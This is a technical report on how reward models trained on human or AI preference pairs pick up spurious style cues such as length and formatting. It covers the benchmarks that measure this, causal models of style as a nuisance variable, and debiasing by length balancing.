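# Debiasing preference data for reward models: balanced pairs, counterfactual pairs and causal models of style

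## How reward models come to prefer style

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. Developers of language models use these scores to pick the best of several answers and in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training that moves a language model towards answers people like. The reward model learns to score responses from a large set of comparisons. For each comparison, a person saw two responses to the same prompt and marked one as better.

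If the preferred responses in a reward model's training comparisons also tend to be longer, more heavily formatted or warmer in tone, the reward model can learn to treat length, formatting or tone as a stand-in for quality. A language model trained on its scores will then produce responses with more of these features. A spurious feature is a property that is correlated with being preferred in the data but does not make the response better. Debiasing means changing the comparisons, or the way the reward model learns from them, so that spurious features no longer raise a response's score.

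### Fitting scores to pairs

Preference data is made up of preference pairs, each with a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way of collecting them. Labellers see a prompt with two responses and either record a win, a loss or a tie, or mark on a scale how strongly they prefer one. Developers then turn these records into trios of prompt, chosen response and rejected response, which don't include the labeller's reasons. Many of the labels now in use come from language models rather than people.

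To get from verdicts to scores, developers use a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, with $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry model then puts the probability that the chosen response wins at

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

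Training adjusts the network to make the observed verdicts as probable as possible, which comes to the same thing as minimising, on average over all pairs, the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If the chosen response scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference is 1, the predicted probability of the actual verdict is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of one minus the predicted probability, so it is nearly three times as large for the misjudged pair as for the correctly judged one (0.73 against 0.27). Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only score differences matter, since adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. The network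 is usually an existing language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single number.

### From scores to a policy

The policy is the language model that developers train or select to score well under a reward model. Developers can use preferences to get a better policy in several ways, which differ somewhat in how the reward model's mistakes affect the policy.

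Best-of-N involves no further training. The policy generates N responses, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In an example from Lambert, four responses to one prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the system keeps the first. Only the order of the scores matters, so a lead of 0.01 has the same effect as a lead of 10.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the policy's weights. It aims at a high average score, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood at the start:

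$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has drifted from the reference model's. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. At each step, the policy generates responses and the reward model scores them. A second network, the value function, predicts the return at each token (a word or word fragment). The update makes tokens more likely when the result exceeds the prediction and less likely when it falls short. A clipping rule stops the update from moving a token's probability much further once it has moved a set distance in the intended direction.

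Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value function. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is the difference between its score and the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Lambert's four scores have a mean of 0.425 and a standard deviation of 0.19, which gives advantages of about +1.4, −0.7, +0.4 and −1.2. Because of the division, a group whose scores barely differ produces updates about as large as a group whose scores differ a lot.

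Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with the score replaced by $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, which measures how much more probable a response is under the policy than under the reference model. A spurious feature in the pairs therefore affects the policy directly.

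### How a cue gets in

The loss depends only on which response was preferred, so a reward model can lower it by using any feature that predicts the preference. For example, *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) points out that if the longer response wins 80% of the pairs, a reward model that only counts tokens is right 80% of the time.

A reward model can lower its loss without reading the responses, by adding a fixed bonus to the longer one. If the longer response wins 80% of the time, the bonus that fits the data best is $\ln 4$, about 1.39, because it makes the predicted probability 0.8. The average loss is then 0.50, against 0.69 for a model that gives every response the same score. A model that weighed the content of both responses and was right 80% of the time with the same confidence would also have a loss of 0.50, so the loss would give no basis for choosing between them. Even if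 a model has learned to judge content to some extent, adding a length bonus lowers its loss further as long as length still predicts the verdict in pairs that content leaves undecided.

Researchers have focused mostly on length, but the same reasoning applies to any feature the network can detect. Liu and colleagues list bold type, bullet points, emojis and stock openings such as "Sure, here is the response:".

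In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used a trained reward model to score three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered its score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66, so best-of-3 selection would have returned the longer false sentence.

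### The length-only reward

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of RLHF's apparent success came from one such cue, length. They trained reward models and PPO policies, all starting from Llama models with 7 billion parameters, on three sets of preference pairs: WebGPT (long-form question answering, labelled by people), Stack (technical questions, labelled by upvotes) and RLCD (assistant dialogue, where a language model generated one response to be better and the other to be worse). The models are small by present standards and the results are dated, but the experimental design is still instructive.

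PPO made responses longer on every dataset, most of all on WebGPT, where the average went from 100 tokens to 230. To separate the effect of length, the researchers sorted responses into buckets 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each bucket, where length is nearly constant. On WebGPT the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within buckets, so 2% of the gain came from something other than length. That share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, though the Stack responses started close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

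The next experiment replaced the learned reward with a formula that depends only on the number of tokens and peaks at a target length somewhat above the starting average (156 tokens for WebGPT). Language models prompted to act as human judges compared the resulting policies with the starting model.

| Wins over the starting model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
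| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of 8 samples, no training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The judges may have liked long answers, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge about their metric, but that does not explain the table's last row very well. On WebGPT, the longest-of-8 responses averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than they won, while the length-only policy won 56% of the time with 118 tokens. PPO with a length-only reward evidently changed something besides length. The researchers guess that the KL penalty ruled out simple padding such as repetition, so the policy lengthened its answers with more descriptive writing. Either way, a policy's win over its starting model is poor evidence that the reward model had learned to recognise quality.

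The study's data favored longer responses only slightly. Always picking the longer response agrees with the label on 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs, well below the 80% in the illustration. By the arithmetic above, 55.7% agreement justifies a bonus of only 0.23 for the longer response and hardly lowers the loss (0.687 instead of 0.693). Surprisingly, the reward model's scores still had an average correlation of 0.72 with length among eight responses to the same WebGPT prompt.

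Training is part of the explanation. Singhal and colleagues tracked the score gap for each training pair over several epochs (passes through the data). For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the reward model learned little from them. Large gaps followed length, and the model's confident mistakes were overwhelmingly on pairs where the shorter response was preferred. The model could learn length easily, and it seems to have done so from a limited number of easy pairs. The other part of the explanation is how the scores are used. When nothing else separates the candidates, a small bonus is enough to decide which response best-of-N selects or to set the direction of a GRPO update.

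The researchers also tried to limit length during PPO by strengthening the KL penalty, adding an explicit length penalty and omitting overlong outputs. Some of these runs failed to train, and those that worked still produced longer responses than the starting model. The researchers therefore attributed the problem mainly to the reward model and its data, although balancing the pairs by length also gave mixed results. They add that length can be a legitimate feature, since a longer answer may be more informative. Removing all effect of length on the scores would lose that legitimate use.

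### The benchmarks

RewardBench gives a reward model prompts in chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, each with a chosen and a rejected response. It counts a win when the chosen response gets the higher score, so guessing yields 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unreleased questions from real users, and the model must pick the one right answer from four, so guessing yields 25%. One of its six domains, Ties, instead checks that a reward model does not strongly favour one correct answer over another equally correct one. Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. Its scores track best-of-N results well but predict PPO results less well, because policies can do markedly worse when the reward model comes from a different family of base models than the policy.

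RM-Bench measures how style affects a reward model's ability to pick the right answer. Each right answer and each subtly wrong one comes in a concise version, a detailed version and a detailed version with Markdown formatting. Normal accuracy is measured on pairs in the same style, Easy accuracy on pairs where the right answer has the richer style, and Hard accuracy on pairs where the wrong answer does. A leading reward model of 2024 had a Hard accuracy of 46.6%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

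Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, altered RewardBench items in 28 ways that should not change the ranking, such as paraphrases, typos and changes of layout, and measured the drop in accuracy. RewardBench's mathematics items contained a formatting cue, because the chosen answer was always in a LaTeX box and the rejected one always under a Markdown heading. One of the alterations, swapping the two formats, could lower accuracy from above 95% to 73%.

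AlpacaEval grades policies rather than reward models. A language-model judge compares a policy's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and the win rate is the policy's average probability of winning. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, and then set the length term to zero. The result is the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the policy would win if its responses were as long as the baseline's. When one GPT-4 model was told to be concise or verbose, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking built from human votes, from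 0.94 to 0.98. The regression has no term for formatting or tone, so a policy can still gain from those.

### Where a repair can go

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, sort earlier fixes into changes to training or architecture and corrections to the scores afterwards. Separating the data from the training objective as well gives three places to intervene. Developers can change the pairs by dropping some, adding some or rewriting responses. They can keep the pairs and change the loss so that it penalizes dependence on a spurious feature. Or they can leave the trained reward model alone and correct its scores, much as the length-controlled win rate corrects a judge's verdicts.

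SteerRM also works on a finished reward model, switching off the internal features that respond to Markdown while the model computes its score. This raised Hard accuracy on RM-Bench by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models, which indicates that formatting was still distorting their scores. This report focuses on repairs to the data and the training objective.

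## Style as a nuisance variable in a causal model of preferences

A reward model learns whatever features predict the preference labels, so anyone repairing the data has to decide which of those features should count. They can't decide this from the pairs alone, because a feature that makes responses better and one that merely appears in good responses can correlate with the labels in the same way. Several research groups have therefore built causal models of preference data. These models usually treat style as a nuisance variable, which affects or accompanies the data but should not influence what the reward model learns.

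### The graph

A causal graph shows which variables affect which. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that changing the first can change the second while the second's other causes stay fixed. The arrows never lead back to where they started, hence the full name, directed acyclic graph. The nodes with arrows into a variable are its parents. Someone who knows the values of the parents learns nothing more about the variable from anything further upstream, so the probability of a whole set of values is a product with one factor per variable:

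$$p(v_1,\dots,v_k)=\prod_j p\big(v_j \mid \text{parents}(v_j)\big).$$

The graph in *RRM*, by Liu and colleagues, has six variables. $X$ is the prompt, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are the responses, and $C$ is the label, which is 1 if $Y_1$ won and 0 if $Y_2$ won. The other two variables are numbers that lie between the texts and the label and are not observed directly. The contextual signal $S$ measures how much better $Y_1$ serves the prompt than $Y_2$ does, so arrows run into it from the prompt and both responses. The artifact $A$ sums up differences that a reader could spot without seeing the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock opening, so arrows run into it only from the responses. Liu and colleagues assume that $S$ and $A$ together contain everything in the texts that is relevant to the label. An arrow runs from $S$ to $C$, so the one open question is whether an arrow also runs from $A$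 to $C$.

They want a reward model without the arrow from $A$ to $C$, so they add responses to other prompts to the training data. Labellers' verdicts may in fact respond to style, but whether a reward model's scores should do so is a decision about what the model is for. If labellers do favour long answers, a reward model without the arrow will predict their verdicts less well, and its developers will have deliberately accepted that.

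### Reading independence off the graph

A rule called d-separation (the "d" stands for dependence) shows what the missing arrow would imply for the data. Two variables can be associated only if an open path of arrows connects them. The arrows can point in any direction, and whether the path is open depends on how they meet at each variable along it.

In a chain such as $Y_1 \to A \to C$, the response affects its length lead, and the length lead affects the label. Looking only at pairs with the same value of $A$ closes the path. In a fork such as $A \leftarrow Y_1 \to S$, the middle variable is a common cause of the other two. A thorough response tends to be both long and good, so $A$ and $S$ rise together although neither affects the other. Holding the response fixed removes this association.

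Conversely, a collider, where two arrows meet head to head as in $X \to S \leftarrow Y_1$, keeps a path closed unless we select on the collider or on something it affects. Suppose someone matches prompts and responses at random, so that the prompt carries no information about the response. If they keep only the matches where the response suits the prompt, a prompt about tax will nearly always come with a response about tax. A set of variables d-separates two others if holding the set fixed leaves every path between them closed. The two are then independent given that set in any data the graph could produce.

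If there is no arrow from $A$ to $C$, then $A$ and $C$ are independent given the two responses, and also independent given $S$. The second independence means that length does not help predict the winner among pairs with the same gap in quality. Liu and colleagues also assume the converse, called faithfulness, which says that any independence in the data reflects a separation in the graph rather than a coincidence.

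Both independences are hard to test. Holding the two responses fixed also fixes their lengths, so the independence holds trivially whether or not the arrow exists. Comparing pairs with equal $S$ would show whether the arrow exists, but no dataset includes $S$.

### A trade-off that changes no prediction

Liu and colleagues prove that ordinary preference data cannot always reveal whether the arrow is there. Leaving out a noise term, they suppose that the label follows

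$$P(C=1)=\sigma(\beta_s S+\beta_a A+\alpha),$$

where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_a$ are the weights on quality and artifact and $\alpha$ is a constant. The arrow from $A$ to $C$ is missing exactly when $\beta_a=0$. Now let $S$ and $A$ be perfectly correlated. For instance, measure $A$ in hundreds of tokens and let $A=2S$, so that each unit of extra quality comes with 200 extra tokens. Then $\beta_s S+\beta_a A=(\beta_s+2\beta_a)S$, and the data can determine only the sum $\beta_s+2\beta_a$. If that sum is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0, all three rows below fit equally well.

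| Weights on $S$ and $A$ | Training pair: $S=1$, $A=2$ | Training pair: $S=-0.5$, $A=-1$ | New pair: $S=1$, $A=-2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 (quality only) | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| 0.4 and 0.3 (both) | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 0 and 0.5 (length only) | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The entries are predicted probabilities that $Y_1$ wins. The rows differ only on a pair that breaks the training pattern, here one where the better response is 200 tokens shorter, so more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. Training will still produce some model, and because length is much easier to compute than quality, that model may well be close to the bottom row.

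Perfect correlation is an extreme case, and the proposition is only that the two possibilities are "not always distinguishable". When the correlation is high but not perfect, some pairs break the pattern, and enough of them will make it possible to estimate the weights precisely, but this can take a lot of pairs. In ordinary linear regression, a correlation of 0.9 between two predictors multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by $1/(1-0.81)$, or about 5.3.

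Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measured how correlation between two features affects reward models. They took responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset that rates truthfulness and instruction-following separately, and generated labels from a formula that gives a quarter of the weight to truthfulness and three quarters to instruction-following. They then varied the correlation between the two ratings in the training pairs. As it rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs of the same kind fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, but accuracy on pairs where the two ratings tended to go in opposite directions fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. An ordinary held-out test set would hardly have shown this larger drop. At a correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.63 found across UltraFeedback as a whole, the two accuracies were 67.8% and 59.7%. Both features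 were real causes of the label here, so the problem isn't peculiar to style.

### Observing a feature and changing it

The three rows of the table do make different predictions about what happens when someone changes the length of a response. In pairs observed as they come, under $A=2S$, responses with a lead of 200 tokens win 73% of the time whichever row is true. Intervention means setting the length lead by hand, regardless of what normally determines it, which deletes the arrows into $A$. If quality gaps are as often negative as positive, giving $Y_1$ a lead of 200 tokens makes it win half the time when only quality matters and 73% of the time when only length matters. In causal notation, the observed probability is $P(C \mid A=a)$ and the interventional one is $P(C \mid do(A=a))$.

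Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned this into a requirement on a predictor. Let $Z$ be the property that should not matter and $X(z)$ the text as it would have read had $Z$ been $z$, with all else unchanged. Counterfactual invariance to $Z$ requires the output of the predictor, written $f$, to be the same for every version of the text:

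$$f(X(z))=f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

For a reward model, this means that a response and its counterpart with a different $Z$ get the same score. The condition must hold for every response, so it is stricter than requiring $Z$ to have no effect on average. It cannot be checked on ordinary data, which contain only one version of each response. Researchers can write the missing version or have a language model write it, but the rewrite may change more than $Z$.

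Without rewrites to compare, Veitch and colleagues look for statistical properties that any invariant predictor must have, though a predictor can have them without being invariant. The required property depends on whether the text came before the label. Where readers judge a finished text and a hidden common cause links $Z$ with the label, the predictions must be independent of $Z$. Where someone wrote the text to fit a label, the predictions must be independent of $Z$ among texts with the same label. Most preference data is of the first kind, but in the RLCD pairs the label came before the text. In one of Veitch and colleagues' tests on product reviews, a training penalty built for the wrong case made the classifier more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

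Invariance helps when the link between the nuisance and the label changes. In another test, classifiers learned to predict whether shoppers would find a review helpful, from data in which positive reviews tended to be the unhelpful ones. When Veitch and colleagues reversed that link strongly enough, the ordinary classifier did worse than chance. Classifiers trained towards invariance did better under the reversal but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set. A policy trained against a reward model can itself cause this kind of shift if it learns to produce long responses that are no better.

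### What preference data must contain

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the prompt and its two responses as a treatment, in the medical sense, and the label as the outcome. Each labeller would give a verdict on any pair they were shown, but the data contains only their verdicts on the pairs they did see. Three conditions are enough to recover the missing verdicts.

- Consistency: the recorded label is the verdict that the labeller would give on that pair.
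- No hidden confounding: nothing unrecorded affects both which texts a labeller sees and what the labeller prefers.
- Overlap, also called positivity: every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing.

Under these conditions, we can use the share of labellers who preferred a response as the share who would prefer it if everyone saw that pair. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the difference in scores from that share. These conditions are sufficient, but weaker ones may be enough, for example when the data comes from several environments.

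Overlap fails for whole texts because almost every response is unique. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a limited number of underlying features determines the score, and require overlap only among those features. Overlap among features often fails too. Complete answers tend to need elaboration, so answers that are both complete and succinct are rare, and prompts about work seldom get informal replies. Under the rule $A=2S$ above, overlap fails completely. The length-controlled win rate also needs overlap, though AlpacaEval doesn't check for it. As *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out, a regression can estimate how length affects a policy's win rate only if that policy has produced both long and short responses.

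Hidden confounding arises when people write their own prompts. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask about niche topics, get replies full of jargon, and like jargon more than other users do. A reward model trained on all users together can then score jargon as if it appealed to everyone, when it appeals only to experts.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a similar case with HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which some labellers judged helpfulness, mostly on ordinary requests, and others judged harmlessness, mostly on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. They used synthetic labels to supply the swapped combinations of objective and prompt type. When each objective appeared only with its own type of prompt in training, all three reward models scored just under 55% on the swapped combinations, barely better than guessing. Accuracy rose as the training data included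 more swapped examples. The best of the three designs discouraged the network from encoding the labeller's objective. This helped considerably, but it could not make up for combinations that were missing altogether. They recommend collecting data in which researchers deliberately vary the features.

### When the prompt asks for the style

Liu and colleagues' graph can accommodate prompts that ask for a particular format, such as a bulleted list or a one-sentence answer, because $A$ covers only what is independent of the prompt. Bullets that the user requested count towards $S$ because they make the response serve the prompt better, while the same bullets in reply to a yes-or-no question belong to $A$. A reward model trained according to the graph should therefore be able to judge formatting, provided it does so in light of the prompt.

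Most prompts are less explicit. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, the best level of conciseness is higher for a summary than for creative writing. Because the type of task changes which length is best, its effect doesn't cancel out when two responses to the same prompt are compared, as a fixed addition to the score would. No single bonus or penalty for length can therefore be right for both tasks. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) adds that for many prompts the expected length is not well defined. In its experiments, varying the length limits in the instructions moved a Llama model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%.

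In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a different causal graph, in which the user's intention $W$, contained in the prompt, and an artifact $Z$ together produce the response. $S$ and $A$, by contrast, are properties of responses already written. The paper assumes that $Z$ is independent of the prompt, so a requested list counts as part of the intention. But this assumption still rules out habits of style that vary with the topic, such as a formal tone in replies about work.

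Both graphs assume that the qualities that should count are the ones that depend on the prompt, but some qualities that matter in a response don't. Liu and colleagues concede that safety is an example. Their method can label two off-topic responses a tie even if one is unsafe, and they suggest filtering such cases out. In Lu and colleagues' method, a safe refusal can look off-topic, so they switch their signal off when it conflicts too strongly with the label. Dependence on the prompt also doesn't guarantee quality. Lu and colleagues trained a decoder to recover the prompt's representation from a response. It ranked human-chosen responses above restyled versions of them in up to 87.7% of cases, but it told chosen responses from rejected ones no better than chance. They regard this as evidence that the decoder adds information the labels lack. A simpler reading is that both responses in a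 typical pair are on topic and differ in some other way.

### Length as padding and length as information

The dispute over length is about whether it only accompanies quality or partly produces it. A stock opening at most accompanies quality, because deleting it leaves the answer as good as before. But cutting a 300-token proof to 100 tokens may remove a step, which would make the proof worse.

Veitch and colleagues cover both cases. They divide a text into a part that $Z$ does not affect, a part that $Z$ affects but that has no bearing on the label, and a part that $Z$ affects and that does bear on the label. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which is more helpful for that reason. They call an association purely spurious when this third part adds no information about the label beyond what is in the rest of the text. Dubois and colleagues instead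 treat length as an undesirable mediator, a variable on the path from the policy to the verdict, and designed the length-controlled win rate to remove every effect that passes through it.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split the quality of a response into two parts. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and freedom from toxicity, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, measured by conditional entropy, and it grows with length. With GPT-4 as the judge, they compared altered GPT-4 answers with ordinary ones. Answers pasted three times over, which were longer but contained no more information, lost more often than they won. Answers padded with broad, unrelated detail lost heavily. Answers that GPT-4 wrote to be detailed beat the ordinary ones, while concise answers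 lost to the ordinary ones.

So length alone does not make this judge prefer an answer, but the experiment doesn't clearly show what does. A triple copy is irritating to read as well as long, and Hu and colleagues attribute its losses to damaged consistency. Their measure of information also rises with word count, so the detailed answers could have succeeded because of information, length or both. Their test of ten reward models has the same ambiguity. All ten scored detailed answers above ordinary ones and ordinary ones above concise ones, with averages of 4.09, 3.23 and 1.16 respectively. Hu and colleagues call this length bias, but by their own account of quality it could equally be a proper response to information.

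The human evaluation is more informative. People compared three kinds of GPT-4 answers with AlpacaEval's usual reference answers, and then with reference answers of similar length.

| GPT-4 prompted to be | Human win rate, usual references | Length-controlled win rate | Human win rate, references of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
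| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

Hu and colleagues object that the length-controlled figures are far from the human ones in the first column. This is partly unfair, since the correction is meant to estimate preferences at equal lengths, not reproduce raw ones. The last column is the better comparison. In its bottom row, people preferred the detailed, relevant and logical answers 58.9% of the time even against references of similar length, while the regression estimated no improvement. The regression seems to have removed some of the effect of content along with that of length. However, the references of similar length may be somewhat weak because GPT-4 had to write them to a set word range.

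### The cost of removing too much

Veitch and colleagues show that an invariant predictor ignores the part of the text that $Z$ affects and that bears on the label, even if that part is informative everywhere the predictor will be used. Invariance is the best policy against shifting correlations if the association is purely spurious and certain other conditions hold, but not in general. A reward model made fully invariant to length would have to give a complete answer and its truncated version the same score.

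Reward models trained on repaired data show some signs of such losses. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that earlier corrections made reward models less accurate by neglecting the legitimate influence of length. Liu and colleagues found that training a reward model to ignore artifacts raised its overall RewardBench score but lowered its reasoning score from 94.6% to 90.6%. They suspect that mathematics and code contain fewer artifacts to remove.

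Correcting for length bias can also overshoot and leave a reward model biased against long answers. For *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) collected three answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a wrong answer, a correct answer of about 170 words, and a version of the correct answer that a language model had stretched to about 480 words. A reward model with no length bias would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was short or long. An older reward model preferred the correct answer more often when it was long. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, preferred it less often when it was long, and in some cases ranked a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

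Fein and colleagues aim to eliminate score differences due to length when correctness is the same, "not global length neutrality". Of the definitions discussed here, this is the easiest to defend, because a longer answer can still earn a higher score by being right. It also requires specifying what must stay the same while length varies. In school mathematics that is the final answer, which a program can check. For an open-ended request it would have to include completeness and relevance, and Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off is harder to measure there.

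## Balancing existing pairs by length

Length balancing is the simplest way to debias preference data. It leaves the responses and labels unchanged and selects training pairs so that the longer response is preferred in half of them. A reward model that only counts tokens is then right half the time, so counting tokens no longer lowers its loss.

### Dropping pairs

In *ChatGLM-RLHF*, Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) describe using this procedure for the chatbot ChatGLM, with 221,866 comparisons. They sorted the pairs into buckets by the size of the difference in tokens between the two responses. Within each bucket, they then evened out the number of pairs where the better response was longer and the number where it was shorter.

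| Difference in tokens | Longer response won | Shorter response won | Pairs kept | Pairs dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | 210 | 190 | 380 | 20 |
| 50–99 | 170 | 130 | 260 | 40 |
| 100–199 | 140 | 60 | 120 | 80 |
| 200 or more | 80 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 800 | 200 |

Within each bucket, the procedure keeps every pair in which the shorter response won and an equal number of randomly chosen pairs in which the longer one won, so it discards a fifth of the data. If the longer response wins a share $p$ of all pairs, and more than half the pairs in every bucket, the share discarded is $2p-1$. Most of the discarded pairs have large length differences, and the procedure removes 60% of the bottom bucket but only 5% of the top one.

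Balancing only the overall counts can leave a length bias within individual buckets. Randomly dropping 200 of the 600 pairs that the longer response won, whatever the length difference, leaves it winning 400 pairs out of 800, yet in the bottom bucket it still wins about 53 out of 73, or 73%. A reward model could therefore still gain accuracy by favoring very long responses. Consistent with this, Hou and colleagues found that narrower buckets reduce length bias more. But narrower buckets also waste more data, because small counts are often uneven by chance. When there is no real preference for longer or shorter responses, balancing drops about 8 pairs on average from a bucket of 100 and 1.5 from a bucket of four.

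Developers can also keep all the pairs and weight them. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) treats dropping, duplicating and weighting examples as ways to reach the same balanced distribution. In the bottom bucket, each pair won by the longer response would get a weight of 0.625 and each pair won by the shorter one a weight of 2.5. The 20 pairs won by the shorter response would then carry half the bucket's weight, so a few wrong labels among them would distort training more.

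### The test on three datasets

Singhal and colleagues balanced their three datasets in buckets 10 tokens wide, dropping the surplus pairs, and trained new reward models on the remaining pairs. They measured accuracy on held-out pairs and, as before, the average correlation between score and length. The table also includes two other changes they made to the data.

| Training data | WebGPT: accuracy, correlation | Stack: accuracy, correlation | RLCD: accuracy, correlation |
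|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Low-confidence half only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Original plus mismatched responses | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation with length on WebGPT and Stack but hardly changed it on RLCD, and it lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points on every dataset.

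Some of that loss in accuracy is probably an artifact of the test set. If the chosen response is usually the longer one in the test pairs too, a bias toward length raises a reward model's accuracy. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) therefore reports accuracy separately for test pairs where the chosen response is longer, which make up 58% of its test set, and for those where it is shorter. For example, with that split, a reward model that is right on 80% of the first group and 50% of the second has an overall accuracy of 67.4%. One that is right on 66% of both groups has a lower overall accuracy, but it does better when the two groups are weighted equally (66% versus 65%).

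Schrouff and colleagues could measure this effect directly because they planted the spurious feature themselves. They trained a classifier to predict whether shoppers found a product review helpful, after attaching one of two nonsense endings to common words such as "the" so that the ending was associated with the rating. Jointly balancing ending and rating lowered the classifier's accuracy from 65.8% to 57.4% on data like its original training set, but raised it from 55.8% to 58.3% on data where the ending carried no information.

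This can't be the whole explanation for WebGPT. With about 1,600 test pairs, an accuracy of 52.6% is barely distinguishable from guessing, and it is below the 55.7% from always picking the longer response. The smaller training set is also unlikely to be the main cause. By the formula above, balancing dropped at least 11% of the WebGPT pairs, compared with 19% for Stack and 26% for RLCD, where the reward models stayed well above chance. More likely, the WebGPT reward model had learned little except length, so it had little else to rely on once length no longer predicted the preferred response in the training data.

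Singhal and colleagues attribute the length bias that survives balancing to the easy, length-driven pairs that dominate training. They tested a version of this idea by training only on pairs where an earlier reward model had low confidence, about half the data. That lowered accuracy and left correlations with length of 0.67 on WebGPT and 0.57 on RLCD, so removing the easy pairs is not enough to eliminate the bias. When they instead removed the pairs with scores near zero, the remaining data had the same length pattern.

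The method in the last row of the table gave higher accuracy than balancing. The researchers added 25% more data by pairing rejected responses with responses chosen for other prompts, and marking each rejected response as preferred for its own prompt. Accuracy held steady or rose slightly, and the correlation fell on all three datasets, though only to between 0.35 and 0.43. On RLCD, the method reduced the correlation much more than balancing did, even though it doesn't target length.

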